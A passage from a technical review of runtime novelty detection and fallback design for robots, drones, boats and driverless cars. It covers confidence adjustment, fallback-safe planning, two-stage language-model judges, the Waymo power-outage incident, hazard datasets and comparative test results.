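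The main limitation is that this detector needs costs the robot has already incurred. It can tell an operator to withdraw a drone from a new site after several close calls, but it can't warn the drone before the first collision. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future, which would again mean trusting a network's predictions in unfamiliar places.

### Lowering confidence instead of raising an alarm

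Mao and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no alarm by using the novelty score to adjust a safety predictor. Their predictor takes a camera image from a small racing car and estimates the probability that the car will still be safely on the track some steps later. They average its estimates over the original image and eight slightly altered copies, giving p, and then compute

adjusted p = L( ln[p/(1 − p)] / T ), with T = T₀ × exp(a × r + b × d)

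Here L is the logistic function and T₀ is an ordinary correction fitted to familiar data. The number r is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, averaged over recent frames and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The number d measures unusual behaviour in the car's steering and predicted motion. The weights a and b are set using familiar data and artificially altered recordings.

Suppose T₀ = 1, a = 1.5 and d = 0. In a familiar scene with r = 0, an estimate of 95% stays at 95%. In a very unfamiliar scene with r = 1, T is about 4.5 and the estimate falls to 66%.

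The researchers tested this on a real car in darkness and with a blurred image, random errors added to the controls, and delayed processing. Calibration error, the average gap between the predictor's confidence and how often it was right, was 0.274 without correction, 0.184 with the best earlier method and 0.116 with theirs. The gain over averaging alone came from the reconstruction error, and adding d made no significant difference. Even control faults raised the reconstruction error, because they pushed the car into positions where the view was unusual.

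The formula pulls every estimate towards 50%, including low ones. In the example above, it raises a 5% chance of staying safe to 34%, so an unfamiliar scene lowers the estimated risk from a danger the predictor has already detected. Kahn and colleagues' planner doesn't have this problem, since uncertainty only raises its estimate of the collision risk. The formula also never moves an estimate across 50%, so it can't turn a wrong "safe" into "unsafe".

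Part of the improvement may also depend on the test data. The car was safe in 43% to 71% of the frames across the four tests, so moving uncertain estimates towards 50% brought them close to the true rate. For a robot that is safe 99.9% of the time, even in new places, the same adjustment could make calibration worse. The adjustment also does not restore lost information. In darkness, the predictor's AUROC for safety 50 steps ahead was 0.547, barely better than chance.

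Mao and colleagues have not yet used the adjusted confidence to control the car. A designer who does so must still decide how low the confidence can fall before the car slows down.

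## What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot's next move is safer than carrying on. Designers can choose from five main fallbacks, each of which is dangerous in some situations. The table lists them from least to most disruptive.

| Fallback | What it assumes | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower speed gives the robot time to react, and nothing will hit it from behind | A car braking on a motorway in dense traffic |
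| Switch to a cautious controller | The controller can sense the hazard | A controller that relies on a laser scanner at the top of a staircase, which the beam may miss |
| Back up to a familiar place | The robot knows the way back, and it is still clear | A robot with only a forward camera reversing towards a child |
| Stop | The robot can stop, and standing still is safe | A car on a railway crossing, or a fixed-wing drone, which stays up only while it moves |
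| Call a person | The connection works, someone is free, and the robot is safe while it waits | A boat drifting towards a fire |

Some systems combine several responses to an alarm. Pomerleau's vehicle slowed down as its reconstructions got worse, Richter and Roy's car switched to a cautious policy, and Wang and colleagues' robot turned away or retraced its path before asking for help.

A robot that calls a person for help always needs another fallback while it waits. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on inland vessels suggesting that an operator needs more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple situations. A car at 50 km/h travels about 280 metres in 20 seconds. The paper also cites a study in which operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one.

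### Why the fallback needs its own information

After an alarm, the camera image, the network that interprets it, or both may be unreliable. A fallback that depends on either may fail for the same reason. For example, if fog hides a parked van, a cautious controller that drives slowly but looks for obstacles with the same camera may still hit the van. A second network can help if the fault is in the first network, but not if mud covers the lens. A second type of sensor is better, although heavy fog can also degrade a laser scanner.

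Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, formally require the fallback to be independent of the vision network. They allow the network's output to become arbitrarily wrong, so the fallback can use only measurements that stay accurate without it. Their simulated drone gets its position from a camera but its tilt and velocity from internal sensors. After an alarm, it can still keep itself level but can no longer determine its position, so it may land on a busy road if it just descends.

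### Keeping a way out at every step

The solution is to prepare the fallback while the camera still works. The method builds on model predictive control, in which a computer plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and then plans again. The researchers add a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe using only the trusted measurements. For the drone, this could mean sitting on the ground away from the road with its motors off. The planner repeats these steps:

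1. Find a normal plan that makes progress towards the goal, and a fallback plan that ends in a recovery set.
2. Check that the fallback plan stays safe for every gust of wind and every position error within set limits.
3. Make both plans start with the same action, so that taking it keeps the fallback available.
4. If there is no alarm, take that action and plan again. If there is one, follow the fallback plan from the previous step.

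In one simulation, the drone had to cross a strip of ground that represented a busy road. It slowed down and kept the landing area on the near side within reach until it found a plan that could get it to the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road. The drawback of the safer method is that the drone slows down before the road even when nothing is wrong.

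The safety guarantee requires an alarm by the time the position error exceeds its limit. A threshold set from familiar images can't ensure this, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate on failures. They run the robot in the new conditions with its true position known, and record the novelty score when the error first exceeds the limit in each run. They then set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of these failures. With 99 recorded failures, a threshold at the fifth-lowest score has a 5% chance of missing a new one, provided it comes from the same conditions. Most novelty detectors need no recorded failures, but this method needs more than 19 for a 5% bound.

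The researchers tested the complete system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The vision network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In a demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway. The researchers then added a fallback that braked the aircraft when the novelty score, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, triggered an alarm. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs in mixed weather. In 900 further runs, the share of missed failures stayed within the bound at every setting. With a 10% bound, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would otherwise have failed.

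This is a good result for reconstruction error, but the test weather came from the same mix as the calibration weather. The system also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the journey.

### Steering back to familiar places

To back out of an unfamiliar place, a robot needs to know which way leads somewhere familiar, and it needs to detect that the place is unfamiliar before it has strayed far. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, describes a monitor that detects unfamiliar situations in less than a tenth of a second and can send a robot back to an earlier state.

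Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SCALE*, use novelty to choose the way back. Their wheeled robot has one forward camera and a map made of stored pictures, and it drives to the place shown in a goal picture. A value network estimates how many steps separate two views. If the current view seems too far from every picture in the map, the robot treats itself as lost. The alarm therefore comes from the value network, and the novelty score only ranks the possible ways back:

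1. A prediction network takes the recent views and many random movements, and predicts the feature vector of the camera view at each of the next few steps.
2. Random network distillation computes the novelty of the last predicted view for each movement.
3. The program gives each movement a cost, and the robot takes the first step of the cheapest one.
4. The robot repeats the process until it recognises a place on its map.

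The cost is

c = N(z_K) + λ × ‖z_K − z_goal‖² + penalties

where z_K is the last predicted feature vector, N is its novelty, and λ sets how strongly the robot prefers views that resemble the goal. The goal term is optional. The penalties discourage movements that are unlikely or hard to carry out, and those that turn the robot too little to show it anything new.

The researchers ran 90 trials with the recovery method and 90 without it in a garden, an office park and a plaza, over distances of up to 200 metres. The robot reached its goal in 86% of trials with the method and 70% without it. On the longest routes, the method raised the number of successful trials from 17 to 24 out of 30. It also increased the average distance before a person had to intervene from 102 to 160 metres.

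The novelty score accounts for only part of this improvement. In a separate comparison, the full system averaged 88%, compared with 82% without the novelty score and 70% without any prediction of future views.

The robot had trained in the same three places where it was tested, with about 35 minutes of driving in each. The tests therefore show that it can recover after straying from known routes or meeting changes such as newly parked cars, but they don't show that it can cope with a new site. Its recovery relies on the same camera and image encoder as its normal driving, so it would fail if the lens were blocked.

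### A fast alarm and a slow judge

A novelty score doesn't show which unfamiliar things are harmless. The robot can often use a large language model to work out what an odd object means for it, but the model may take many seconds to respond.

The language-model monitor built by Elhafsi and colleagues, which caught most of the trucks carrying traffic lights, had no fast stage. It checked the list of objects in view twice per second of simulated driving, looking for anything that might confuse the car. It caught 92% of 50 anomalies, including billboards and an elephant in the next lane. It also raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations, or about one every two seconds. The object detector that produced the lists caused most of the errors, for instance by describing a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With perfect object lists, the language model caught every anomaly and the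 false alarm rate fell to 8%.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* adds a fast stage, in a system called AESOP, that computes a nearest-neighbour score from a small language model's feature vector for the scene description. After an alarm, a large language model reads the description and either lets the robot continue or chooses one of several prepared fallbacks.

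The planner extends the fallback-safe method to cover the wait for the large model's answer. It keeps a recovery plan for every possible answer and makes these plans identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the model may take. In practice, the drone slows down while it waits and can still follow any of the plans when the answer arrives. In 500 simulated flights, AESOP always reached the recovery area that the language model chose. The earlier fallback-safe planner, which did not account for the wait, reached it in 23% of flights, and a planner that looked for an escape route only after detecting danger reached it in 15%.

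The 100% success rate shows only that the drone could carry out the language model's choice, not that the choice was good. The simulation also allowed just 1.5 seconds for an answer. When the researchers sent queries from a real drone's computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone flying at the simulated average speed of 2.5 metres a second would travel 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. The fast stage took about 0.05 seconds.

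In a driving simulation, the best fast anomaly score, computed from perfect object lists, caught 95% of anomalies and flagged 5% of ordinary scenes. In a separate test on written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If one system combined both stages at these rates and their errors were independent, the second stage would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of ordinary scenes, but it would also lower the share of dangerous anomalies caught from 95% to about 85%.

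The two-stage design loses its advantage if the fast score rises just because the scenery has changed. One version compared whole images instead of descriptions. Its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when the stored images no longer covered the test routes, so the large model would have had to check more than half of all ordinary scenes.

### Thinking before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called FORTRESS, which does the slow reasoning in advance. During normal flight, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, picks out possible landing places. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". These queries take about 4 to 16 seconds each. After an alarm, a smaller model takes 0.011 seconds to check whether the objects near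 a point resemble any of the listed dangers, and a planner takes 1.28 seconds on average to find a route.

The quick check can distinguish a ladder from a person on a ladder, but its accuracy depends on the text model it uses. The model that did best on written descriptions of boat scenes averaged 97% accuracy across safe and dangerous cases, but only 73% on data from a walking robot in a room under construction, where another model reached 90%. Ganai and colleagues also treat each danger as a fixed circle, so the method doesn't yet handle moving hazards. People still have to write the list of fallback types.

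Christensen and colleagues adapted the two-stage design for boats. Their system, Semantic Lookout, uses a vision-language model to choose between holding position and following one of several numbered paths drawn over the camera image. At least 11 people judged which options were acceptable in each of 40 harbour scenes, half of which had hazards added by an image generator. The best model took about 16 seconds to choose, and its choice was acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position. In ten simulated fire scenes, its choices brought the boat 0.3 metres closer to the fire on average after 10 seconds, but 3.5 metres further away after a minute.

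The complete system also worked in five trials on the water, although the researchers raised the alarm by hand. The model they used took about 30 seconds to respond, and an operator might already have taken over by then.

*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses no alarm. A vision-language model continually recommends which of its planned paths a pavement robot should take, and the robot keeps moving while it waits for each recommendation. A recommendation's weight shrinks with its age Δt as exp(−Δt/τ), where τ is usually 3 to 5 seconds. In simulation, the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time when recommendations were delayed by up to 5 seconds.

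On recordings of difficult scenes, the best model's choices were on average 1.16 metres from the path a human driver took, compared with 1.64 metres for the planner's. In routine scenes the model did worse than the planner, which supports consulting it only after an alarm. The model took 8.1 seconds to respond in the recorded tests. With τ at 4 seconds, advice that old would have only 13% of its original weight.

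Delays remain long in recent systems. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, a 2026 study of a rover planner, the median time to answer a question about a camera image was 18.5 seconds. The patrol robot in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) took anywhere from 2.5 to 25.2 seconds to respond, and a planner like AESOP's has to allow for the slowest answer. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes that checks at every control step must take little computation and be fixed in advance, while a slow model's judgement can arrive late only if the fast part of the system can tolerate the delay.

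### When a whole fleet needs help

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when hundreds use it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

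According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but their requests came in a concentrated spike. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

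Such a system can jam quickly when requests surge. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 200. If a power cut makes every moving car ask once an hour, the queue grows until 800 cars are waiting. It then levels off because the 200 cars still moving send only 200 requests an hour, which the staff can answer.

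According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

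Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for help, but fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch a car's mistakes. Waymo doesn't explain what triggers a request, so the incident is evidence about the limits of human help but not about any particular novelty score. False alarm rates measured on ordinary days are a poor guide to how many cars in any fleet will need help at once.

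### Flagged scenes as training data

Every alarm also identifies a scene that the training data may lack. Richter and Roy's method uses such scenes for retraining. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* proposes learning from the slow model's outputs, so that a harmless anomaly does not trigger a second query when it reappears.

Relabelling a scene as familiar before retraining the navigation network is dangerous because it can silence the alarm without making the robot any better at handling the scene. A nearest-neighbour detector accepts an image, and any similar ones, as soon as someone adds the image's feature vector to the store. The navigation network stays the same until someone retrains it with the correct action.

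Wrong verdicts can also become permanent. At the rate in the air-taxi test, GPT-4 would dismiss 11 of every 100 dangerous anomalies, and if the robot then stored those scenes as harmless, it might never ask about them again. A safe outcome doesn't prove that a scene is harmless either, because an obstacle that the robot passed safely at walking pace may be dangerous at a higher speed.

Relabelling can distort the threshold too. In the earlier conformal prediction example, the threshold was the 95th smallest of 99 calibration scores. Suppose a designer adds ten flagged images that all scored higher than the original 99. The threshold becomes the 105th smallest of 109 scores, which is the sixth lowest score among the flagged images, so five of the ten fall below it. The false alarm guarantee no longer holds, because the designer chose those images for their high scores instead of sampling them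 from normal operation.

A safer procedure is to keep flagged scenes apart until someone has labelled the correct action, retrained the navigation network and tested it on similar scenes not used in training. Scenes where the network was wrong should stay labelled as failures, because Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone's method needs them to limit missed detections.

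## Test results from ground robots, drones and aircraft

Most tests of novelty scores on robots and aircraft use recordings in which researchers have marked some frames as anomalous. These tests measure how well a score identifies the marked frames. They are weaker evidence of how well it predicts failure, because some marked frames may be harmless and a crash may follow a frame that nobody marked.

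### Hazards in tunnels and corridors

The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA) in Lugano, Switzerland, has published several large collections of labelled recordings. According to *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (2022), the group made its own because the data researchers usually use don't resemble what a robot encounters. Researchers usually take photographs already sorted into classes and treat some classes as normal and the rest as anomalies.

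*Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2022) describes drones that inspect aqueduct tunnels several kilometres long with no connection to their operators. If a drone crashes, the operators lose it and don't know what it hit. It may be better for the drone to turn back when it sees something unusual, so that the operators can inspect the images and tell it to ignore anything harmless next time.

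The paper presents three image datasets. In simulated tunnel flights, the anomalies were dust, wet ceilings and hanging roots. A real drone in a factory encountered artificial mist and a tape stretched between two walls. A wheeled robot in university corridors encountered eight kinds of anomaly, including puddles, loose screws and a tilted or dirty camera. The researchers labelled the frames by their own judgement and left out of the scored test any frame in which the anomaly wasn't clearly visible, which excludes the distant views that would give a robot the most warning.

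The tests included several versions of an autoencoder. One shrank the whole image to 64 by 64 pixels and rebuilt it. Another rebuilt 64-by-64 patches cut from the full-resolution image and averaged the reconstruction errors. The table gives the AUROC for both.

| Anomaly | Whole image, shrunk | Full-resolution patches |
|---|---|---|
| Camera defect | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mist | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Wet ceiling | 0.87 | 0.88 |
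| Mats on the floor | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Hanging roots | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Puddles | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Screws on the floor | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Average of the three collections | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The mist result confirms that fog can lower reconstruction error in practice. A small patch of mist has little contrast, so the autoencoder rebuilds it easily and gives it a lower score than a patch of ordinary factory wall. In the shrunken image, the autoencoder couldn't reproduce the mist's large-scale shape, so the error rose.

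Screws were undetectable in the shrunken image, where each pixel averages 64 original ones. Mantegazza and colleagues point out that screws can puncture a robot's inflated tyres but are irrelevant to a drone.

The researchers also ran the whole-image version on board a drone. In one factory sequence, the score passed the threshold in the mist and again at the tape. But across the labelled test frames, the same version separated tape from normal scenes no better than chance (AUROC 0.48).

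### Adding known anomalies to the training data

Operators usually have a few pictures of past trouble, and it seems wasteful not to use them. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, used such pictures to train a normalising flow on an autoencoder's codes. Outlier exposure means showing a detector examples of anomalies during training. For each pair of a normal and an anomalous frame, they added the penalty

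max(0, 100 + s(normal) − s(anomaly))

where s is the novelty score, the negative log density. If the normal frame scores 150 and the anomaly 180, the penalty is 70. It disappears once the anomaly scores at least 100 more than the normal frame.

The test used 56,100 corridor frames from new recordings, with 16 kinds of anomaly in the collection as a whole.

| Method | Known anomalies in training | AUROC |
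|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | No | 0.67 |
| Flow | No | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained to separate normal from anomalous | Yes | 0.73 |
| Flow with outlier exposure | Yes | 0.80 |

The full training set had 18,201 anomalous frames, but most of the benefit came from far fewer. The flow reached 0.75 with 64 of them, and the gain levelled off after about 1,000. The classifier needed more examples, and with fewer than 64 it did worse than a flow trained without anomalous frames.

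The gain hardly carries over to kinds of anomaly that were absent from training. The researchers repeatedly picked some kinds at random for training and measured detection of the others, which improved slightly once training included more than six kinds and otherwise stayed about the same. Most of the rise to 0.80 therefore comes from recognising known kinds of anomaly in new recordings. This is useful because some hazards recur, and the extra training didn't make the flow worse at detecting other anomalies. But it helps little with unforeseen hazards, which are the main reason to use a novelty detector.

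*Hazards&Robots* (Mantegazza, Xhyra and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's final collection, which has 324,408 frames and 20 kinds of anomaly. The researchers placed objects in the corridors by hand, and a person drove the robot towards each one. Four kinds (people, robot defects and two kinds of object attached to the robot) make up 58% of the anomalous test frames. Puddles account for only 93 frames out of 84,576 and screws for 157, so a detector could miss all of them without any visible change in its overall AUROC.

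A person steered during the corridor collections, so the recordings contain no mistakes by a navigation network. Some of the marked anomalies, such as hanging cellophane, were harmless. The scores therefore measure how well a detector notices a changed corridor and can't show how many crashes it would prevent.

### Small hazards and nearest neighbours

In *Patch Memory Bank k-NN for Semi-supervised Visual Hazard Detection*, Wozniak and Krzeszowski (2026) address the problem of small objects by scoring each patch of an image separately. Their program finds the training images most similar to the new image as a whole, then compares each patch of the new image with patches from those images. The image gets the score of its least familiar patch. With DINOv2 features, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.81 on 2,669 test images.

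An image generator added the test hazards, including broken glass, fire and spilled liquid, to pictures from a real robot, and the researchers checked each result by hand. On average, the edited pictures' whole-image feature vectors were only about 2.5% further from the training images than those of the unedited pictures. This suggests that the editing didn't change the general look of the scenes, although the detector could still have picked up local traces of it. The small difference also shows why a whole-image distance would struggle to detect these hazards.

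### Monitors for aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues tested monitors against a network's actual errors. They used computer-generated views of 79 runways that weren't in the training data and degraded these images in five ways, at three strengths each.

The design-conditions monitor can't help with degraded images because it checks the aircraft's position and angles, which don't change when the image degrades. That leaves the novelty monitor, which uses four simple image properties, and the failure monitor, which examines the landing network itself. The failure monitor takes the last-layer values for runways the network located correctly in training, sorts them into groups, and records the range of each value within each group. If a new detection's values don't fit the ranges of any group, the monitor rejects the detection.

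The table covers the middle strength of each change. The percentages are derived from the published figures.

| Change | Network wrong | Novelty monitor: wrong cases rejected | Novelty monitor: right cases rejected | Failure monitor: wrong cases rejected | Failure monitor: right cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brightness | 45% | 99% | 98% | 28% | 16% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
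| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Random noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 37% |

The novelty monitor rejected nearly all images with altered brightness, defocus blur or noise, whether or not the network was right about them. Under frosted-glass blur, it rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without blur, although the network's error rate had nearly doubled. Presumably this blur leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges within their usual ranges.

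The failure monitor was somewhat selective under brightness and fog, but under noise it rejected right answers about six times as often as wrong ones, probably because it checks only the runways the network reports. If noise hides the runway and the network reports nothing, the monitor has nothing to reject. A failure monitor for a landing system would also need to detect when the network misses a runway, for example by checking whether a runway seen a moment ago has vanished.

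These results support running both monitors, as Dario and colleagues recommend, but neither reliably identified the network's errors. All the images were synthetic, and the study didn't test what an aircraft should do after a rejection.

### A robot arm that is about to fail

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) look for warning signs of failure inside the controller, OpenVLA, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that handles objects, so the study provides no direct evidence about navigation.

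The researchers changed only the images the model received. The arm succeeded in 17 of 100 attempts with a black rectangle over part of the view, compared with 57 when the view was clear. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to recognise the steps just before a failure. The classifier separated those steps from others within failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.972. A score based on how much the model's actions varied under slight image changes had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

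The AUROC of 0.972 is less impressive than it looks. The training and test attempts had the same tasks and starting positions, so the classifier may have learned to recognise particular situations. It may also have learned how far along an attempt was, since failures tend to come late. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it, without retraining the classifier, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

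With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from clear-view attempts, the monitor averaged 3.32 warnings per clear-view attempt. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the arm often failed even with a clear view. Mahato and Ren treat the figure as a check on the threshold rather than a false alarm rate, but a robot that interrupted itself this often would be hard to use.

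The arm never failed in 100 attempts with altered colours, yet it failed 43 times with unaltered images. This odd result makes comparisons between the conditions less certain. If the result is accurate, it is another case in which unfamiliar images did no harm.

The study suggests that a navigation controller's internal values are worth examining for signs of trouble, but it doesn't show that such signs would appear in a new building. The view from a moving robot changes far more during normal operation than the view of a tabletop, which could hide a weak signal or cause more false alarms.

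### A navigation model that loses its way

NaVILA is a model that follows written directions through a building, such as "go past the sofa and stop at the stairs". To detect when the robot goes astray, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, monitor three of the model's 1,024 attention heads. An attention head is a small part of the model that assigns weights to different pieces of the input. In the selected heads, the weights move through the instruction as the robot moves along the route, but they tend to spread over many words when it goes astray.

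The monitor divides the current spread of the model's attention by the average spread over the previous ten steps. It raises an alarm if this ratio stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. A constant spread gives a ratio of 1, so the alarm also goes off if the model's attention fails to narrow over those nine steps.

A program labelled a simulated run as off the path if the robot kept moving away from the next point on the correct path. In buildings absent from training, the attention monitor flagged 41.9% of the runs that went off the path and 9.6% of those that didn't. A simple check for whether the robot had stopped making progress flagged 29.6% and 5.9%. The attention monitor's settings came from the training buildings, where it flagged 43.9% and 9.6%, so it performed almost as well in new buildings.

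In the labelled data, NaVILA stayed on the path in 55.9% of new runs in familiar buildings and 56.0% of runs in unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar buildings would therefore not have helped predict in which runs the robot would leave the path. But the routes in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

The delay is a serious weakness. On the physical robot, the model makes about one decision every three seconds, so a nine-step delay lasts about half a minute. That may be soon enough to notice a wrong turn, but it is far too late to prevent a collision. Jeong and colleagues leave collision avoidance to a separate controller, which uses a laser scanner and also returns the robot to its last good position after an alarm.

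### Models trained on many robots

GNM, ViNT and NoMaD are navigation models trained on recordings from several kinds of robot. *RVN-Bench* (2026) describes them as general-purpose and able to control new robots without further training. Fewer places should be unfamiliar to a model trained on offices, pavements and woodland.

*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* tested GNM, ViNT, NoMaD and two newer models, NaviBridger and CrossFormer, on a tracked robot and a four-legged one. The trials show where the models fail, although they didn't include a novelty score. In a short, straight office corridor, which the researchers considered familiar, GNM and ViNT reached the goal in all three trials. NoMaD and CrossFormer collided in all three, and NaviBridger collided in two.

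The outdoor test took place in a snowy car park, chosen because it differed greatly from the training data. GNM finished an average of 1.1 metres from the goal on a 19-metre route there. On a 28-metre loop through an office, it finished an average of 9.5 metres away and collided in five of ten trials. The office route was longer and had more obstacles, so the two tests differed in more than familiarity. Even so, a monitor that stopped GNM in the snow but not in the office would have stopped it where it performed better. The three other models tested in the snow finished further from the goal than GNM. ViNT and NoMaD finished about 10 metres away on average, yet reported reaching the goal in every trial.

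Another test required the robot to enter the third of several similar doors. CrossFormer and NoMaD each signalled success in all five trials, but stopped an average of 10.6 and 8.0 metres from the goal, respectively. Every door looked ordinary, so an alarm for unfamiliar images would not have helped.

The researchers also added blur and sun flare to the stored pictures that served as the robot's map, but left the live camera images unchanged. GNM recognised the goal in one of three trials with blurred stored pictures, compared with three of three without blur. A novelty score that examined only the live images could not have detected the problem, so a monitor for this type of model also needs to check the stored pictures.

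Broad training seems to make obviously unfamiliar places less of a problem, at least for GNM, but it also makes "unfamiliar" harder to define. Adding images to a nearest-neighbour store can lower a new scene's distance to the closest stored image but never raise it. Novelty scores based on this distance therefore tend to fall as the training collection grows, whether or not the model has become safer in the scene.

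A single threshold is also hard to set when the training images come from different environments. Suppose office images usually lie within 1 unit of another office image, while woodland images, which vary more, lie within 5 units of another woodland image. A detector trained only on offices might use a threshold of 1.5 and flag a strange object at a distance of 3. If half the training images came from woodland, a threshold at the 99th percentile of all the distances would be close to 5, and the detector would miss the object. Separate thresholds would help, but someone would have to decide how to divide the data and which threshold to use in a new place.

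Wang and colleagues added a novelty score to GNM and detected most of the failures they staged on a real robot. But those failures were clearly unlike the training data, so the trials don't show whether the score would detect a collision with an ordinary desk or a wrong choice between similar doors.

### The results side by side

The table adds some earlier results for comparison, but the measures differ too much to rank the methods. The snow test had no novelty score.

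| Study | Machine | What was unfamiliar | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellhausen and colleagues | Four-legged robot, recorded walks | Ground unlike its safe footholds | AUROC for ground labelled dangerous by hand | 0.95 in sun, with depth data |
| Mantegazza and colleagues, three collections | Simulated drone, real drone, wheeled robot | Mist, roots, puddles and other anomalies | AUROC for frames labelled by hand | 0.82 on average |
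| Mantegazza and colleagues, outlier exposure | Wheeled robot driven by a person | 16 kinds of anomaly | AUROC for frames labelled by hand | 0.73, or 0.80 with known anomalies in training |
| Wozniak and Krzeszowski | Indoor robot, edited pictures | Hazards added by an image generator | AUROC for edited pictures | 0.81 |
| McAllister and colleagues | Small car, recorded drives | A new building | Crashes averted if the car stops half the time | 24% with novelty alone, against 50% for stopping at random |
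| Dario and colleagues | Landing aircraft, synthetic images | Moderate fog | Network errors and right answers rejected by the novelty monitor | 76% and 79% |
| Wang and colleagues | Four-legged robot, live trials | Staged blackouts, blockages and moving obstacles | Failures detected | 90% to 100% |
| Mahato and Ren | Simulated arm | Partly covered or shifted view | AUROC for steps just before a failure | 0.97 covered, 0.69 shifted |
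| Jeong and colleagues | Simulated robot following directions | New buildings | Off-path and on-path runs flagged | 42% and 10% |
| *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* | Tracked robot using GNM | Snow | Average distance from the goal at the end | 1.1 m in snow, 9.5 m in a familiar type of office |

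## Test results and incidents in road vehicles

In a driving simulator, a car can crash hundreds of times without hurting anyone, so researchers can compare a monitor's alarms with actual failures instead of someone's judgement of which images look unusual.

### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor that uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to predict when a car will hit something or leave the road. The researchers chose these outcomes because a new scene has no single correct steering angle, and a small steering error may do no harm if the car corrects it.

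The tests covered three steering networks, including NVIDIA's. Each network drove two laps of three simulated tracks under eight conditions, at up to 30 miles an hour. One condition was the normal weather of the training data. The others were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. Light and weather changed gradually in 60-second loops.

SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a curve to the errors from normal driving, whereas Richter and Roy take a percentile directly from the data:

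1. Train the autoencoder on images from normal driving and record its reconstruction errors.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to those errors.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε, and set the threshold θ at the value that the fitted curve exceeds with probability ε.
4. On the road, average the errors of the last few frames and raise an alarm if the average passes θ.

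The gamma density of an error e is

f(e) = β^α × e^(α − 1) × exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

where α sets the curve's shape, β sets its scale, and Γ(α) makes the total probability 1. The reason for using this curve is that if each pixel's error roughly follows an ordinary bell curve, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma curve. For one set of images, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392. The average error is then 0.038, and the threshold works out at about 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

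A fitted curve can give a threshold for very rare errors even when the data contain few of them. However, the threshold's accuracy depends on how well the curve fits in its upper tail, where there is little data to check the fit.

To score the monitor, the researchers divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before a failure. The table shows the results with ε set to 5%. DeepRoad, an earlier method, compares an image's features with those of training images. The researchers wrote their own version of it because its code wasn't public.

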